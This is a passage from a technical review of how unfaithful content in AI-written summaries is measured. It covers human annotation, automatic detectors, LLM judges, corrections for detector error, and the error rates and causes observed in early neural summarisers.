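The studies differ on how much disagreement comes from oversight and how much from ambiguity. Oversight accounts for most of the disagreement between Nahum's experts, but Seo's team found more ambiguous items than wrong labels. They used a broad criterion, however, counting an item as ambiguous if either annotator still found a point debatable. More careful checking would probably resolve most first-round disagreement, but perhaps around one item in ten in collections like these would remain disputed. Ding found that a similar share of summary sentences, 9%, need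 outside knowledge to verify, though this is only one source of ambiguity.

### What a careful study should report

Oversights and ambiguity call for different remedies. A study can reduce oversights by using trained annotators, small units of text and a second protocol that looks for errors the first one missed. It should report agreement as measured before any discussion, both as a raw percentage and as kappa or alpha, and say how many labels the discussion changed. More checking won't resolve ambiguity, so the study should also state what outside knowledge annotators could use and report disputed cases separately.

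Readers also need to know how the researchers chose the texts, how many claims a typical text contains, and what rule they used to combine the labels. Publishing each annotator's labels would let others apply a different rule, but only 2 of the 44 papers that Krishna and colleagues examined did so. When the choice of rule changes the rate a lot, a range is more informative than a single figure. For the 400 texts that Mechanical Turk workers labelled for Nahum, the range would be 4% to 64%, so readers would at least know not to rely on the 24% that a majority vote gives.

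## Can software measure faithfulness?

Checking summaries by hand takes too long to repeat for every new language model, so the rates on public leaderboards usually come from detectors. A detector takes a source and a summary and returns a label, or a score that a cut-off turns into a label. Researchers test detectors on summaries that people have already labelled. A detector's sensitivity is the share of unfaithful summaries that it flags, and its specificity is the share of faithful summaries that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

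$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, used balanced accuracy to compare detectors on six sets of news summaries, because plain accuracy misleads when one label is rare. In one of the sets, 90.6% of the summaries are faithful. A detector that labeled every summary faithful would be right 90.6% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

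### Entailment

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Given the library item, a good model would classify "Mayor Ana Ruiz backed the closure" as contradicted and "The library opened in 1931" as neither entailed nor contradicted. Detectors built on such models apply the strict view, because they treat any statement the source doesn't entail as unfaithful. They can't distinguish the claim that the library opened in 1931 from the claim that it opened in 1958.

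Most entailment models learn from pairs of single sentences and do badly when the first text is a whole article. Laban and colleagues give an example in which nothing in the source supports the last of a summary's three sentences, yet an entailment model run on the full texts put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built a detector called FactCC that compares each summary sentence with the whole source. They had no suitable training data, so they made some by damaging sentences from news articles. For the library item, the procedure would run as follows:

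1. Pick a sentence from the source, such as "The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library", and label it faithful.
2. Translate it into another language and back, and label the resulting paraphrase faithful too.
3. Swap a name, number or pronoun in these sentences, or add or remove "not", and label the results unfaithful. A swap of names could produce "the Ana Ruiz library".
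4. Delete or repeat a few words at random in all the examples, so that the detector learns to tolerate clumsy wording.

FactCC was trained on about a million examples, half of them unfaithful. Its balanced accuracy was 74% on 503 summary sentences that the researchers had labelled themselves. The same base model reached 52% when trained on ordinary entailment data.

FactCC's weakness is that it learns from errors that rules can produce. None of its rules turns "opposed" into "backed", because the swaps cover only names, numbers and pronouns, and the negation rule needs an auxiliary verb such as "was". Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved common-sense errors, which people spot easily but are hard to produce by rule. When Laban and colleagues tested FactCC on the BBC summaries from Maynez's study, its balanced accuracy was 58%.

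Laban and colleagues kept the ordinary entailment models and changed what they compared. Their detector, SummaC, pairs every source sentence with every summary sentence. Suppose a summary of the library item reads "The council voted to close the library. Mayor Ana Ruiz backed the closure." The entailment probabilities might be:

| | "The council voted to close the library" | "Mayor Ana Ruiz backed the closure" |
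|---|---|---|
| Source sentence on the vote | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Source sentence on the mayor | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Highest in the column | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column, which is the best support for that summary sentence, and averages these values. The score here is about 0.50. If the summary had eight more sentences, each with a score of 0.97, the average would rise to 0.88 even though the summary would still misstate the mayor's position. A second version applies learned weights to the full distribution of values in each column, which raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%.

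SummaC can also reject good summaries. The faithful paraphrase of the library item reports the vote and the mayor's objections in one sentence, and neither source sentence alone entails both. Comparing summary sentences with blocks of two source sentences would fix this case, but in Laban's tests it raised balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points.

*MiniCheck* (2024) addresses the same problem with better training examples. For each atomic claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the claim only when combined, and then a document that includes both. For "The mayor opposed the closure", the sentences might be "Ana Ruiz is the mayor" and "Ruiz spoke against closing the library". A second document omits one of them, so it doesn't support the claim. To label both documents correctly, the detector has to combine information from different sentences. Other examples start from real articles, with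 sentences removed one at a time. Training on 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset produced a detector with 770 million parameters that nearly matched GPT-4. Running it on 13,000 test items cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

### Comparing answers to questions

Another approach is to ask the same questions of the summary and the source. QAGS, the method in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, has four steps:

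1. Mark the names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers.
2. Generate questions that have those answers, and keep the 20 most probable.
3. Have a question-answering model answer each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. Score each pair of answers by the words they share, and average the scores.

*FEQA* describes a similar method that answers the questions only from the source and compares the results with the phrases marked in the summary.

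For the summary that dates the library to 1958, one question might be "When did the Elm Street library open?" The summary's answer is "1958" and the source doesn't give one, so the score is 0. The question "How did the council vote?" gets "7 to 4" from both texts and scores 1. Answers that partly match score twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. "Mayor Ana Ruiz" and "Ana Ruiz" score 2 × 2/5, or 0.8, although they name the same person.

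The summary in which Ruiz "backed" the closure is harder to catch. The answers are always names or noun phrases, so the false verb ends up in the question: "Who backed the closure?" A good question-answering model would find no answer in the newspaper item. A weaker one might answer "Ruiz", the only person mentioned, and the false claim would get a perfect score. Maynez and colleagues found real cases like this. One faulty summary said that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer from the source, "coal", matched the summary's.

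A manual check of 100 question-answer pairs for *FEQA* found that about 94% of the questions were mostly grammatical and correct, and that the question-answering step worked properly on 78%. Question-answering methods are also slow. In Laban's tests they processed between 20 and 40 documents a minute, while SummaC processed more than 400.

### Checking atomic claims

A program can also split a summary into atomic claims and have an entailment model or an LLM judge check each one against the source. The summary with the false year would give four claims: the council voted 7 to 4, the vote was on Tuesday, the vote was to close the Elm Street library, and the library opened in 1958. The result can be the share of claims that are supported, here three of four, or a verdict on the whole summary, which fails if any claim is unsupported.

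Checking each atomic claim separately is useful mainly because it shows a reader where the error is. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a summary sentence says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects the one about labour. Of the sentence's four atomic claims, only the claim that experts disagree about the weather fails.

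The evidence that splitting texts into claims makes detectors more accurate is weak. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and doubled the cost, while the MiniCheck detector got slightly worse. In tests reported in *FIZZ* (2024), FActScore, a well-known method that uses splitting, scored 60.8% on recent summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 68.0% on BBC ones. AlignScore, which doesn't need such splitting, scored 62.5% and 69.6%, but the differences are within the margins of error.

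Splitting a summary into claims also increases false alarms. If a checker independently rejects 2% of supported claims, it will wrongly reject about a third of faithful summaries with 20 claims. The calculation is the same for a summariser that gets 2% of its claims wrong, so checker errors and summariser errors are easy to confuse. Splitting also requires many more checks. In an example from *MiniCheck*, biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41 claims, so checking each claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

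### HHEM and the choice of cut-off

The company Vectara trained a small detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), for its public hallucination leaderboard. HHEM gives each pair of source and summary a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. If the faithful paraphrase of the library item scored 0.93 and the summary in which Ruiz "backed" the closure scored 0.12, only the second would count as a hallucination. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5, so a score of 0.49 counts as much as one of 0.01.

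The open version of HHEM has only 110 million parameters, and anyone can download it. Vectara keeps most details of the model's training confidential. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by researchers at Vectara and three universities, reports that the model's balanced accuracy is 77% on summaries by older specialised models, 69% on meeting summaries and 53% on FaithBench. The FaithBench figure may be unfairly low, because HHEM was one of the detectors whose disagreements determined which passages went into the set.

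No single cut-off suits every kind of summary. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, found that the best cut-off for each of several earlier detectors was higher for CNN and Daily Mail summaries than for BBC summaries. BBC summaries use more wording that isn't in the source article, so even faithful ones tend to score lower. A detector with a fixed cut-off may therefore penalise a summariser for paraphrasing. *MiniCheck* treats the choice of cut-off as less important, because most detectors give scores close to 0 or 1 and small changes to the cut-off have little effect.

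### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. Its prompt contains the source, the summary and an instruction such as "Decide whether the source supports everything in the summary", and the judge can explain its verdict. Its accuracy depends a good deal on the prompt's wording. In the Vectara researchers' tests on four datasets, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy averaged 73.0% with a prompt for checking lists of claims and 77.4% with a prompt to reason step by step about the whole summary.

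FaithJudge, which the same researchers introduced in 2025, gives the judge examples that people have labelled. For the library item, the prompt might contain the item and several earlier summaries of it, with "1958" marked as an unwanted hallucination and "1931" as a benign one. The judge then labels a new summary of the same item. The researchers tested this on FaithBench by showing the judge nine of a passage's ten summaries with their labels and asking about the tenth. OpenAI's o3-mini had a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with these examples, compared with 68.8% for the best prompt that had none. Adding more examples made it catch more hallucinations and raised false alarms only slightly.

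The poster for *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* shows FaithJudge's verdict on a summary by the model Grok-3. The summary called a chemical "carcinogenic" where the source had "reportedly carcinogenic". It also said that the chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen", when the source said only that it had been planned for Xiamen before protests. Both errors are easy to miss on a quick reading. FaithJudge also flagged "no casualties" where the source had "no reports" of casualties, a difference some annotators would probably let pass.

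The 84% doesn't measure how well the judge would do on a new article. Different models often make the same mistake about a passage, so the labelled examples can contain the same error the judge has to find. Those examples are useful for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but a company checking summaries of its own documents would first have to pay people to label several summaries of each document. The figure also leaves out summaries that annotators called benign or questionable. When those were included and counted as unfaithful, FaithJudge scored 77.6% on the leaderboard's selection of FaithBench summaries.

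### How well the measures match people

Maynez and colleagues made one of the first comparisons in 2020, on single-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They calculated how closely each measure's ranking of the summaries followed human labels:

| Measure | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.12 |
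| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Question answering | 0.04 | 0.03 |

*FEQA*, published the same year, reported nearly the opposite. On BBC summaries, its question-answering method had a correlation of 0.21 with human judgements of faithfulness, and entailment had −0.04. The two studies used different entailment models and question generators. *FEQA* also kept only sentences that most annotators had found meaningful, whereas Maynez and colleagues used every summary in their sample. Even a single method's results can vary widely with the texts. QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgements on CNN and Daily Mail summaries but only 0.17 on BBC ones.

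A comparison on one dataset is weak evidence about which family of measures is best. Larger comparisons don't support ranking question-answering measures first. On Laban's six datasets, SummaC beat the best question-answering method by five points, and FEQA, another question-answering method, came close to the bottom with 58.7%. Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Trust but Verify*, a review of more than 40 studies, where they called question-answering measures the most effective tools for assessing factual consistency.

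Tang and colleagues found a problem with those larger comparisons too. They combined nine sets of labelled summaries into a collection called AggreFact and sorted the summaries by the age of the summariser. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, detectors' balanced accuracy was on average about ten points lower for the newest summarisers than for the oldest. One question-answering method fell from 80.3% to 61.6%. Most of the labelled summaries came from the old systems, which made crude errors such as repeating themselves. Much of the apparent progress in detection therefore came from catching errors that newer summarisers no longer made.

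Later test sets use newer text. LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced, combines ten datasets that mostly contain sentences written by language models, including answers to questions as well as summaries. The best results on each collection were:

| Test | Best detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC's six datasets (2021) | SummaC | 74.4% |
| AggreFact, newest summarisers, CNN and Daily Mail (2022) | QuestEval (question answering) | 70.2% |
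| AggreFact, newest summarisers, BBC (2022) | DAE (entailment between parts of sentences) | 70.2% |
| LLM-AggreFact (2024) | GPT-4 | 75.3% |
| Average of four datasets (2025) | GPT-4o | 77.4% |
| FaithBench, with labelled examples (2025) | FaithJudge | 84.0% |

The scores rise slowly partly because the tests get harder. Even a perfect detector would score below 100%, because some of the human labels are wrong. LLM-AggreFact's site, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, later listed a larger, seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck as its best model, so small trained detectors remained competitive with much larger general models.

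GPT-4o and o3-mini are well behind the models of late 2026, so a current model would probably be a better judge. Fox and colleagues tested judges on clinical notes in 2026 and found them fairly good at detecting added or altered content, but those errors were planted and may have been easier to find than natural ones.

### What detector errors do to a rate

A detector with a respectable balanced accuracy can still give a very misleading hallucination rate. Suppose that 3% of a model's summaries are unfaithful, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 92%. For 1,000 summaries, the expected results are:

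| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Faithful | 78 | 892 | 970 |
| Total | 102 | 898 | 1,000 |

The detector reports a rate of 10.2%, more than three times the true one, and three-quarters of the summaries it flags are faithful. In general,

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

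When hallucinations are rare, most of the measured rate comes from false positives. Even a model that never hallucinated would get a measured rate of 8%. When hallucinations are common, the detector can underestimate the rate. If 60% of the summaries were unfaithful, it would report 51%.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

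$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

With the numbers above, it gives (0.1016 − 0.08)/0.72, or 3%. But the correction depends heavily on knowing the specificity. If the specificity were 90% instead of 92%, the same measured rate would imply a true rate of 0.2%, and if it were 94%, 5.6%.

Few studies label enough faithful summaries to estimate specificity precisely. FaithJudge passed 176 of the 203 summaries that annotators considered faithful, a specificity of about 87%, with a margin of error of nearly five percentage points either way. It flagged 322 of 396 unfaithful ones, a sensitivity of 81%.

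The correction magnifies errors when the detector is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. The denominator equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is 0.68 for FaithJudge but only 0.05 for HHEM on FaithBench. With HHEM, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of about 19 points in the corrected rate. For a detector that guesses at random, the denominator is zero and the measured rate contains no information about the true rate.

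The correction also fails if sensitivity and specificity were measured on a different kind of text from the text being scored. FaithJudge wrongly flagged 13% of faithful summaries on FaithBench, yet its leaderboard lists models with total hallucination rates of about 6%. The formula would give these models negative rates. Probably FaithBench is unusually hard, and FaithJudge raises fewer false alarms on the leaderboard's other material or on summaries by newer models.

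A safer method is to have people check random samples of both the flagged and the passed summaries from the set the detector scored. In the example, they would find that about 24% of the flagged summaries and 0.7% of the passed ones are unfaithful. Weighting these by the size of each group gives an overall rate of 3%, without using a specificity measured on another dataset. The sample of passed summaries has to be large because missed errors are rare.

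Detector error distorts rankings less than it distorts rates. If the detector's error rates are the same for every model, a model with a higher true rate will also have a higher measured rate, though the gap shrinks. With the detector above, true rates of 3% and 6% become 10.2% and 12.3%, so a model that hallucinates twice as often looks only slightly worse. The ranking can reverse if one model's style causes more false alarms. Suppose a second model is unfaithful 5% of the time but stays so close to the source's wording that the detector's specificity on its summaries is 98%. Its measured rate would be 5.9%, and it would rank ahead of the model with a true rate of 3%.

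The Vectara researchers ranked FaithBench's ten models by human labels, counting all kinds of hallucination. Compared with that ranking, the HHEM leaderboard put 16 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the opposite order, and FaithJudge reversed six.

### Judges and their own model family

An LLM judge may give higher scores to responses from its own model family, a risk described in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard for answers based on long documents, combines verdicts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro because of this risk.

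The Vectara researchers tested for this bias by using three models as judges in FaithJudge, and found little sign of it. Both o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash as having the fewest hallucinations, while Gemini ranked itself second, with a count of 31 to o3-mini's 29. This evidence is reassuring but limited, since it covers only three judges, all guided by human-labelled examples. A better test would check whether each judge misses more human-labelled errors in its own summaries than in other models'.

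A judge can also miss its own model's errors without favouring that model's output. A model that has learned the wrong opening year for the Elm Street library may add "1958" when it writes a summary and fail to flag that year when it judges one. Using judges from different companies helps only if they have not learned the same mistake. Combining judges doesn't always improve accuracy. On FaithBench, a majority vote of four models, including o3-mini, scored 80.2%, while o3-mini alone scored 84.0%.

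### Scoring well by copying

All these measures reward copying. QAGS gives its highest score to a summary identical to the source, because every question then gets the same answer from both. Entailment measures have the same weakness, since an article always entails its own first sentence. For its leaderboard, Vectara prompts models for concise summaries and tracks replies of five words or fewer as refusals, which discourages empty answers. But its researchers acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying some or all of the article.

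Using a detector to choose among summaries can still make the output more faithful. Maynez and colleagues used an entailment model to choose the best of four systems' summaries for each article. People judged 31.5% of the chosen summaries faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, partly because the other three systems scored much lower on it. Maynez and colleagues recommend combining entailment with a measure such as ROUGE, which compares the summary with a reference, so that a system can't score well by repeating the opening of every article.

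ROUGE is a poor guide to the quality of current models' summaries, so reporting how much they copy would be more useful. *FEQA* did this for several older systems. In the summaries that See and colleagues' system produced from CNN and Daily Mail articles, 35% of sentences were exact copies of source sentences and another 34% were unbroken pieces of them. Only 7% of the three-word sequences were absent from the source, compared with 71% in the human-written references. *FEQA* removed such copied sentences before asking people to judge faithfulness. A leaderboard could do the same, or list the share of copied text beside each model's hallucination rate.

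## How often early neural summarisers were unfaithful, and why

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers checked thousands of machine-written news summaries by hand. The share they found unfaithful ranged from 8% to 97%, depending on the system, the articles and the rules for counting. The systems were specialised and trained on pairs of documents and reference summaries. Because researchers also had the references, they could test whether the errors came from the training data or the models.

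### Headlines from single sentences

In *Faithful to the Original*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) describe their study as the first to explore the faithfulness of abstractive summaries. They used Gigaword, a dataset of about four million news items in which the source is an article's opening sentence and the reference summary is its headline. In one source, the repatriation of thousands of Bosnian Muslims was delayed after the UN refugee agency pulled out of a joint scheme to return refugees to north-west Bosnia. The system wrote "bosnian moslems postponed after unhcr pulled out of bosnia", which wrongly describes the people as postponed and the agency as having left the country. The summary still had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.57 because it contains four of the reference's five words.

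They checked 100 of this system's headlines and classed 27 as fake, 68 as faithful and 5 as too incomplete to judge. The result covers only one system's headlines and has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but later papers often cite it as evidence that about 30% of generated summaries are unfaithful.

The system tended to treat the words nearest a verb as its subject and object. To correct this, Cao and colleagues used grammar-analysis software to extract short statements of who did what from each source, and gave a new model both the statements and the source. They trained it on the same headlines, but only 6 of its 100 outputs were fake, so the training data can't have been the only cause.

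### Three counts of CNN and Daily Mail summaries

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, studied summaries of whole CNN and Daily Mail articles rather than headlines. The reference summaries in this dataset are bullet-point highlights. Nine crowd workers judged every sentence, and a statistical model combined their labels, giving more weight to reliable workers. A summary counted as incorrect if any of its sentences was incorrect. One article said that Prince George might soon become an older brother because the duchess was due to have her second child in April. Its summary said that "prince george is due to give birth to her second child". Other summaries confused numbers, attributed quotations to the wrong person or reported a possibility as a fact.

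The system built by See and colleagues, which can copy words from the article, made errors in 8% of its summaries. FastRL, which selects sentences and then rewrites them, made errors in 26%, and Bottom-Up, which first selects the words it may copy, made errors in 25%. Length doesn't explain the difference, since Bottom-Up wrote the shortest summaries. Falke and colleagues suggest that the two newer systems erred more because they were more abstractive. *FEQA* found that they copied less, with 21% of FastRL's three-word sequences and 22% of Bottom-Up's absent from the article, about three times the share for See's system.

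Two later studies had people judge some of the same systems on the same dataset. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had three workers judge every sentence, and counted a summary as wrong if a majority found an error in any sentence. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three workers judge one randomly chosen sentence from each summary. The error rates were:

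| System | Summaries (Falke) | Summaries (FRANK) | Sentences (Dreyer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues' system | 8% | 26.5% | 7.5% |
| FastRL | 26% | not tested | 18.5% |
| Bottom-Up | 25% | 62.6% | 32.7% |
| BertSum (pretrained) | not tested | 27.2% | 10.0% |
| BART (pretrained) | not tested | 23.8% | 8.8% |
| Basic neural summariser | not tested | 74.8% | not tested |

In all three studies, Bottom-Up erred at least twice as often as See's system. But the rates differ widely between studies, and the gap between 8% and 26.5% is too large to be chance. It arises partly because Pagnoni and colleagues also counted sentences too garbled to understand and pronouns that referred to nobody. These made up about half of the errors they found in the summaries by See's system.

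### The 500 BBC articles

The highest rates came from XSum, the BBC dataset whose references are the articles' opening sentences. Maynez and colleagues chose 500 articles at random and collected a one-sentence summary of each from four systems, plus the journalist's own. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries alongside its article, marked any unsupported words and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as containing a hallucination of a given type only if all three annotators had applied that label to at least one word.

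| Summary by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Extrinsic but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues' system | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.2% |
| TConvS2S (convolutional network) | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.0% |
| TranS2S (transformer, not pretrained) | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 3.4% |
| BertS2S (transformer, pretrained) | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 6.6% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

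Each percentage is a share of one author's 500 summaries. "Either" is less than the sum of the two types because some summaries contained both.

By this definition, the journalists' summaries were unfaithful about as often as the machines'. Their opening sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so the journalists didn't necessarily make mistakes.

Annotators checked the systems' unfaithful summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google, and a summary counted as true only if all three annotators accepted it. Across the four systems, only about 6% of the summaries with extrinsic hallucinations passed, and the rest were false or at least not unanimously accepted. Maynez and colleagues state that over 90% of the hallucinations by BertS2S were erroneous too, but their table implies slightly under 90%. They didn't check the journalists' additions, which they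 presumed to be true.

Requiring all three annotators to mark the same word lowers the measured rates. Pagnoni's team used a majority vote on summaries by the same four systems from Maynez's study and found errors in 84% to 97% of them. See's system, which had the second-lowest rate in Maynez's table, tied for the highest in Pagnoni's, at 96.9%, partly because it wrote more meaningless sentences than the others.

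A yes-or-no label per summary also does not show how much of the summary is unsupported. See's system and BertS2S had extrinsic hallucinations in nearly the same share of summaries, but annotators marked 12,075 words as extrinsic in the summaries by See's system and 9,302 in those by BertS2S, or 23% fewer.

### Seven types of error

FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues' dataset, records the kinds of mistakes each system made. It covers 2,250 summaries in total, with five systems summarising 250 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and four summarising 250 from the BBC. Workers who found an error in a sentence assigned it to one or more of seven types. The table illustrates each type with the library item, in which the council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library and Mayor Ana Ruiz opposed the closure. The last two columns give the lowest and highest shares among the systems tested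 on each dataset.

| Type | Example | Share of a system's errors, CNN and Daily Mail | Share of a system's errors, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation: the verb is wrong | Ruiz backed the closure. | 4–11% | 10–16% |
| Entity: a participant is wrong | The council opposed the closure. | 25–56% | 24–32% |
| Circumstance: the time, place or manner is wrong | The council voted on Monday. | 0–13% | 11–23% |
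| Coreference: a pronoun refers to the wrong person or to nobody | The council voted to close the library. She opposed it. | 15–39% | 0–1% |
| Discourse link: two statements have the wrong connection | Ruiz opposed the closure, so the council voted for it. | 0–9% | 0–1% |
| Out of article: the article lacks the information | The library opened in 1931. | 4–17% | 34–45% |
| Grammar: the sentence is too garbled to understand | The council library have closing voted. | 10–24% | 1–13% |

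On average, 43% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 92% of the BBC summaries contained an error. The CNN and Daily Mail summaries mostly confused who did what or used a pronoun without naming the person. The BBC summaries are single sentences, so they have little room for errors in the links between sentences. Their most common fault was including information from outside the article, which is also the main fault of the BBC reference summaries.

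The total error counts are more reliable than the breakdown by type. On 201 sentences, the workers' majority labels agreed closely with an expert's (kappa 0.86). But even when all three workers found an error in a sentence, their agreement about its type was only 0.39. They often disagreed about whether a claim misstated the article or went beyond it, and they tended to overlook pronouns with no antecedent because they knew from the article who was meant.

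Some of these error types became rarer as systems improved. *FRSUM* (2022) applied the same scheme to summaries by the pretrained model T5 and by its own system. It combined coreference, link and grammar errors into one category because they seldom occurred.

### Did the systems learn it from the references?

The BBC figures suggest that they did, since all four systems added facts at about the same rate as the journalists. But the journalists knew the story, while a system had often learned only what kind of fact to add. Presumably true additions in the references can therefore lead to false ones in the output.

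Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, examined 300 Gigaword headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the source sentence. In one example, the source sentence said that Microsoft was unveiling a new operating system, and the headline added that the unveiling was on Thursday.

Their explanation is that the standard training loss has no upper limit. The loss is 0.7 when a model gives the reference's next word a probability of 0.5, and 6.9 when the probability is 0.001. A model that never guessed at missing facts would therefore have a very large loss whenever a headline contained one. The average loss was 34.3 for headlines with new facts and 20.5 for the others.

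If training on such headlines makes models unfaithful, ignoring them should help. Kang and Hashimoto first trained a model on all the headlines so that it learned to write fluently, then continued training while skipping the headlines with the highest loss. People rated this model's headlines as more factually accurate than those from models trained with other methods, and about as accurate as the reference headlines.

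That supports blaming the data, but the method can identify bad references only if they have a high loss. A reference may also have a high loss because its wording is unusual, and an invented fact may be easy to predict. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) found only a marginal difference in loss between clean and noisy examples, so the method could not reliably identify which ones to skip.

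### Conversations that add even more

*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) directly compared hallucination in training data and in models' output, using dialogue instead of summaries. In its three datasets, people chatted about a topic while looking at a short text about it, and models then learned to reply in the same way. Two linguists checked 200 human replies from each dataset and 200 replies from each model. A reply counted as hallucinated if the text didn't fully support it, even if the reply was true or only gave an opinion.

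| Replies by | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the training data | 62.0% | 66.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| DoHA | 68.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% |
| CTRL | 36.0% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

The rates for people are high mainly because the definition counts disclosures of opinions, feelings and personal experiences as hallucinations. These disclosures are normal in conversation, and they made up between 51% and 62% of people's hallucinations. A model that imitates people will claim to have a favourite film, which is a more serious fault in a program than in a person.

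GPT-2 and DoHA hallucinated more often than the people whose replies they learned from, so imitation can't account for all of their hallucinations. Dziri and colleagues suggest several other causes, including random sampling of words and errors that build up as a reply gets longer, but they didn't test these separately.

CTRL is a version of GPT-2 with added signals that steer it towards objective and supported replies. On Wizard of Wikipedia, its hallucination rate was far below that of the training data, which shows that a model need not reproduce the faults in that data. However, linguists judged 42% of its replies to be supported but uncooperative, usually because it had copied the source text without responding to what the other speaker said.

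### Errors that the references do not explain

Unlike GPT-2, which amplified hallucination, the BBC systems had total rates close to the journalists' 76.9%. But between 16.9% and 19.9% of their summaries misrepresented material in the article, compared with 7.4% of the journalists'. A system that only reproduced the faults of its references should have had an intrinsic rate of about 7%. Maynez and colleagues attribute the excess to poor understanding of the document as a whole. Some of it could still come indirectly from the training data, if a system learned to add a name and took the wrong one from the article.

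Repetition and incoherence more clearly come from the models themselves. Annotators found repeated material in 9% to 18% of the models' summaries and incoherent material in 10% to 20%. The rates in the journalists' summaries were 0% and 0.8%, so the models can't have learned these faults from those summaries.

Pretraining gives a more direct test, because TranS2S and BertS2S have the same basic design and were trained on the same BBC articles. The main difference is that TranS2S started from random parameters and BertS2S from parameters pretrained on a large amount of other text. Pretraining reduced the share of unfaithful summaries from 79.3% to 73.1% and raised the share that were either faithful or true from 25.3% to 34.7%.

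The gain was modest, and nearly three-quarters of the pretrained system's summaries were still unfaithful. The reference summaries created an incentive to add facts, which a better model could not remove. Pretraining also exposes the model to more text, so the effect of the model cannot be fully separated from the effect of the data. The additional true statements probably came from facts in that text, while the drop in intrinsic hallucinations, from 19.1% to 16.9%, may reflect better reading of the article.

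### Were the better systems just copying more?

A system can become more faithful by copying more, without getting better at writing summaries. Copying appears to explain most of the advantage of See's system over Bottom-Up. In Falke's study, 92% of summaries from See's system were correct, compared with 75% from Bottom-Up, a gap of 17 points. In the human judgements reported in *FEQA*, which exclude copied sentences, the gap was 6 points, with See's system scoring 70% for faithfulness and Bottom-Up 64%.

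Copying doesn't explain the gains from pretraining. In the same test, the pretrained BertSum scored 95%, even though 39% of the three-word sequences in its judged sentences were new, compared with 13% for See's system. On BBC articles, where at least 97% of the three-word sequences in each system's judged sentences were new, BertSum scored 61%, while See's system and TConvS2S scored about 40%.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, raised the same doubt about methods designed to improve faithfulness. They divided Gigaword's reference headlines into four groups by coverage, the share of a headline's words that also occur in the source. They trained a separate copy of BART on each group, with no attempt to make it faithful. These four models show how faithful a system becomes just by learning from references that copy more. Three workers judged each model's headlines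 for 200 articles.

| Model | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the references that copy least | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Trained on the references that copy most | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Trained on all references | 76.1% | 83.3% |
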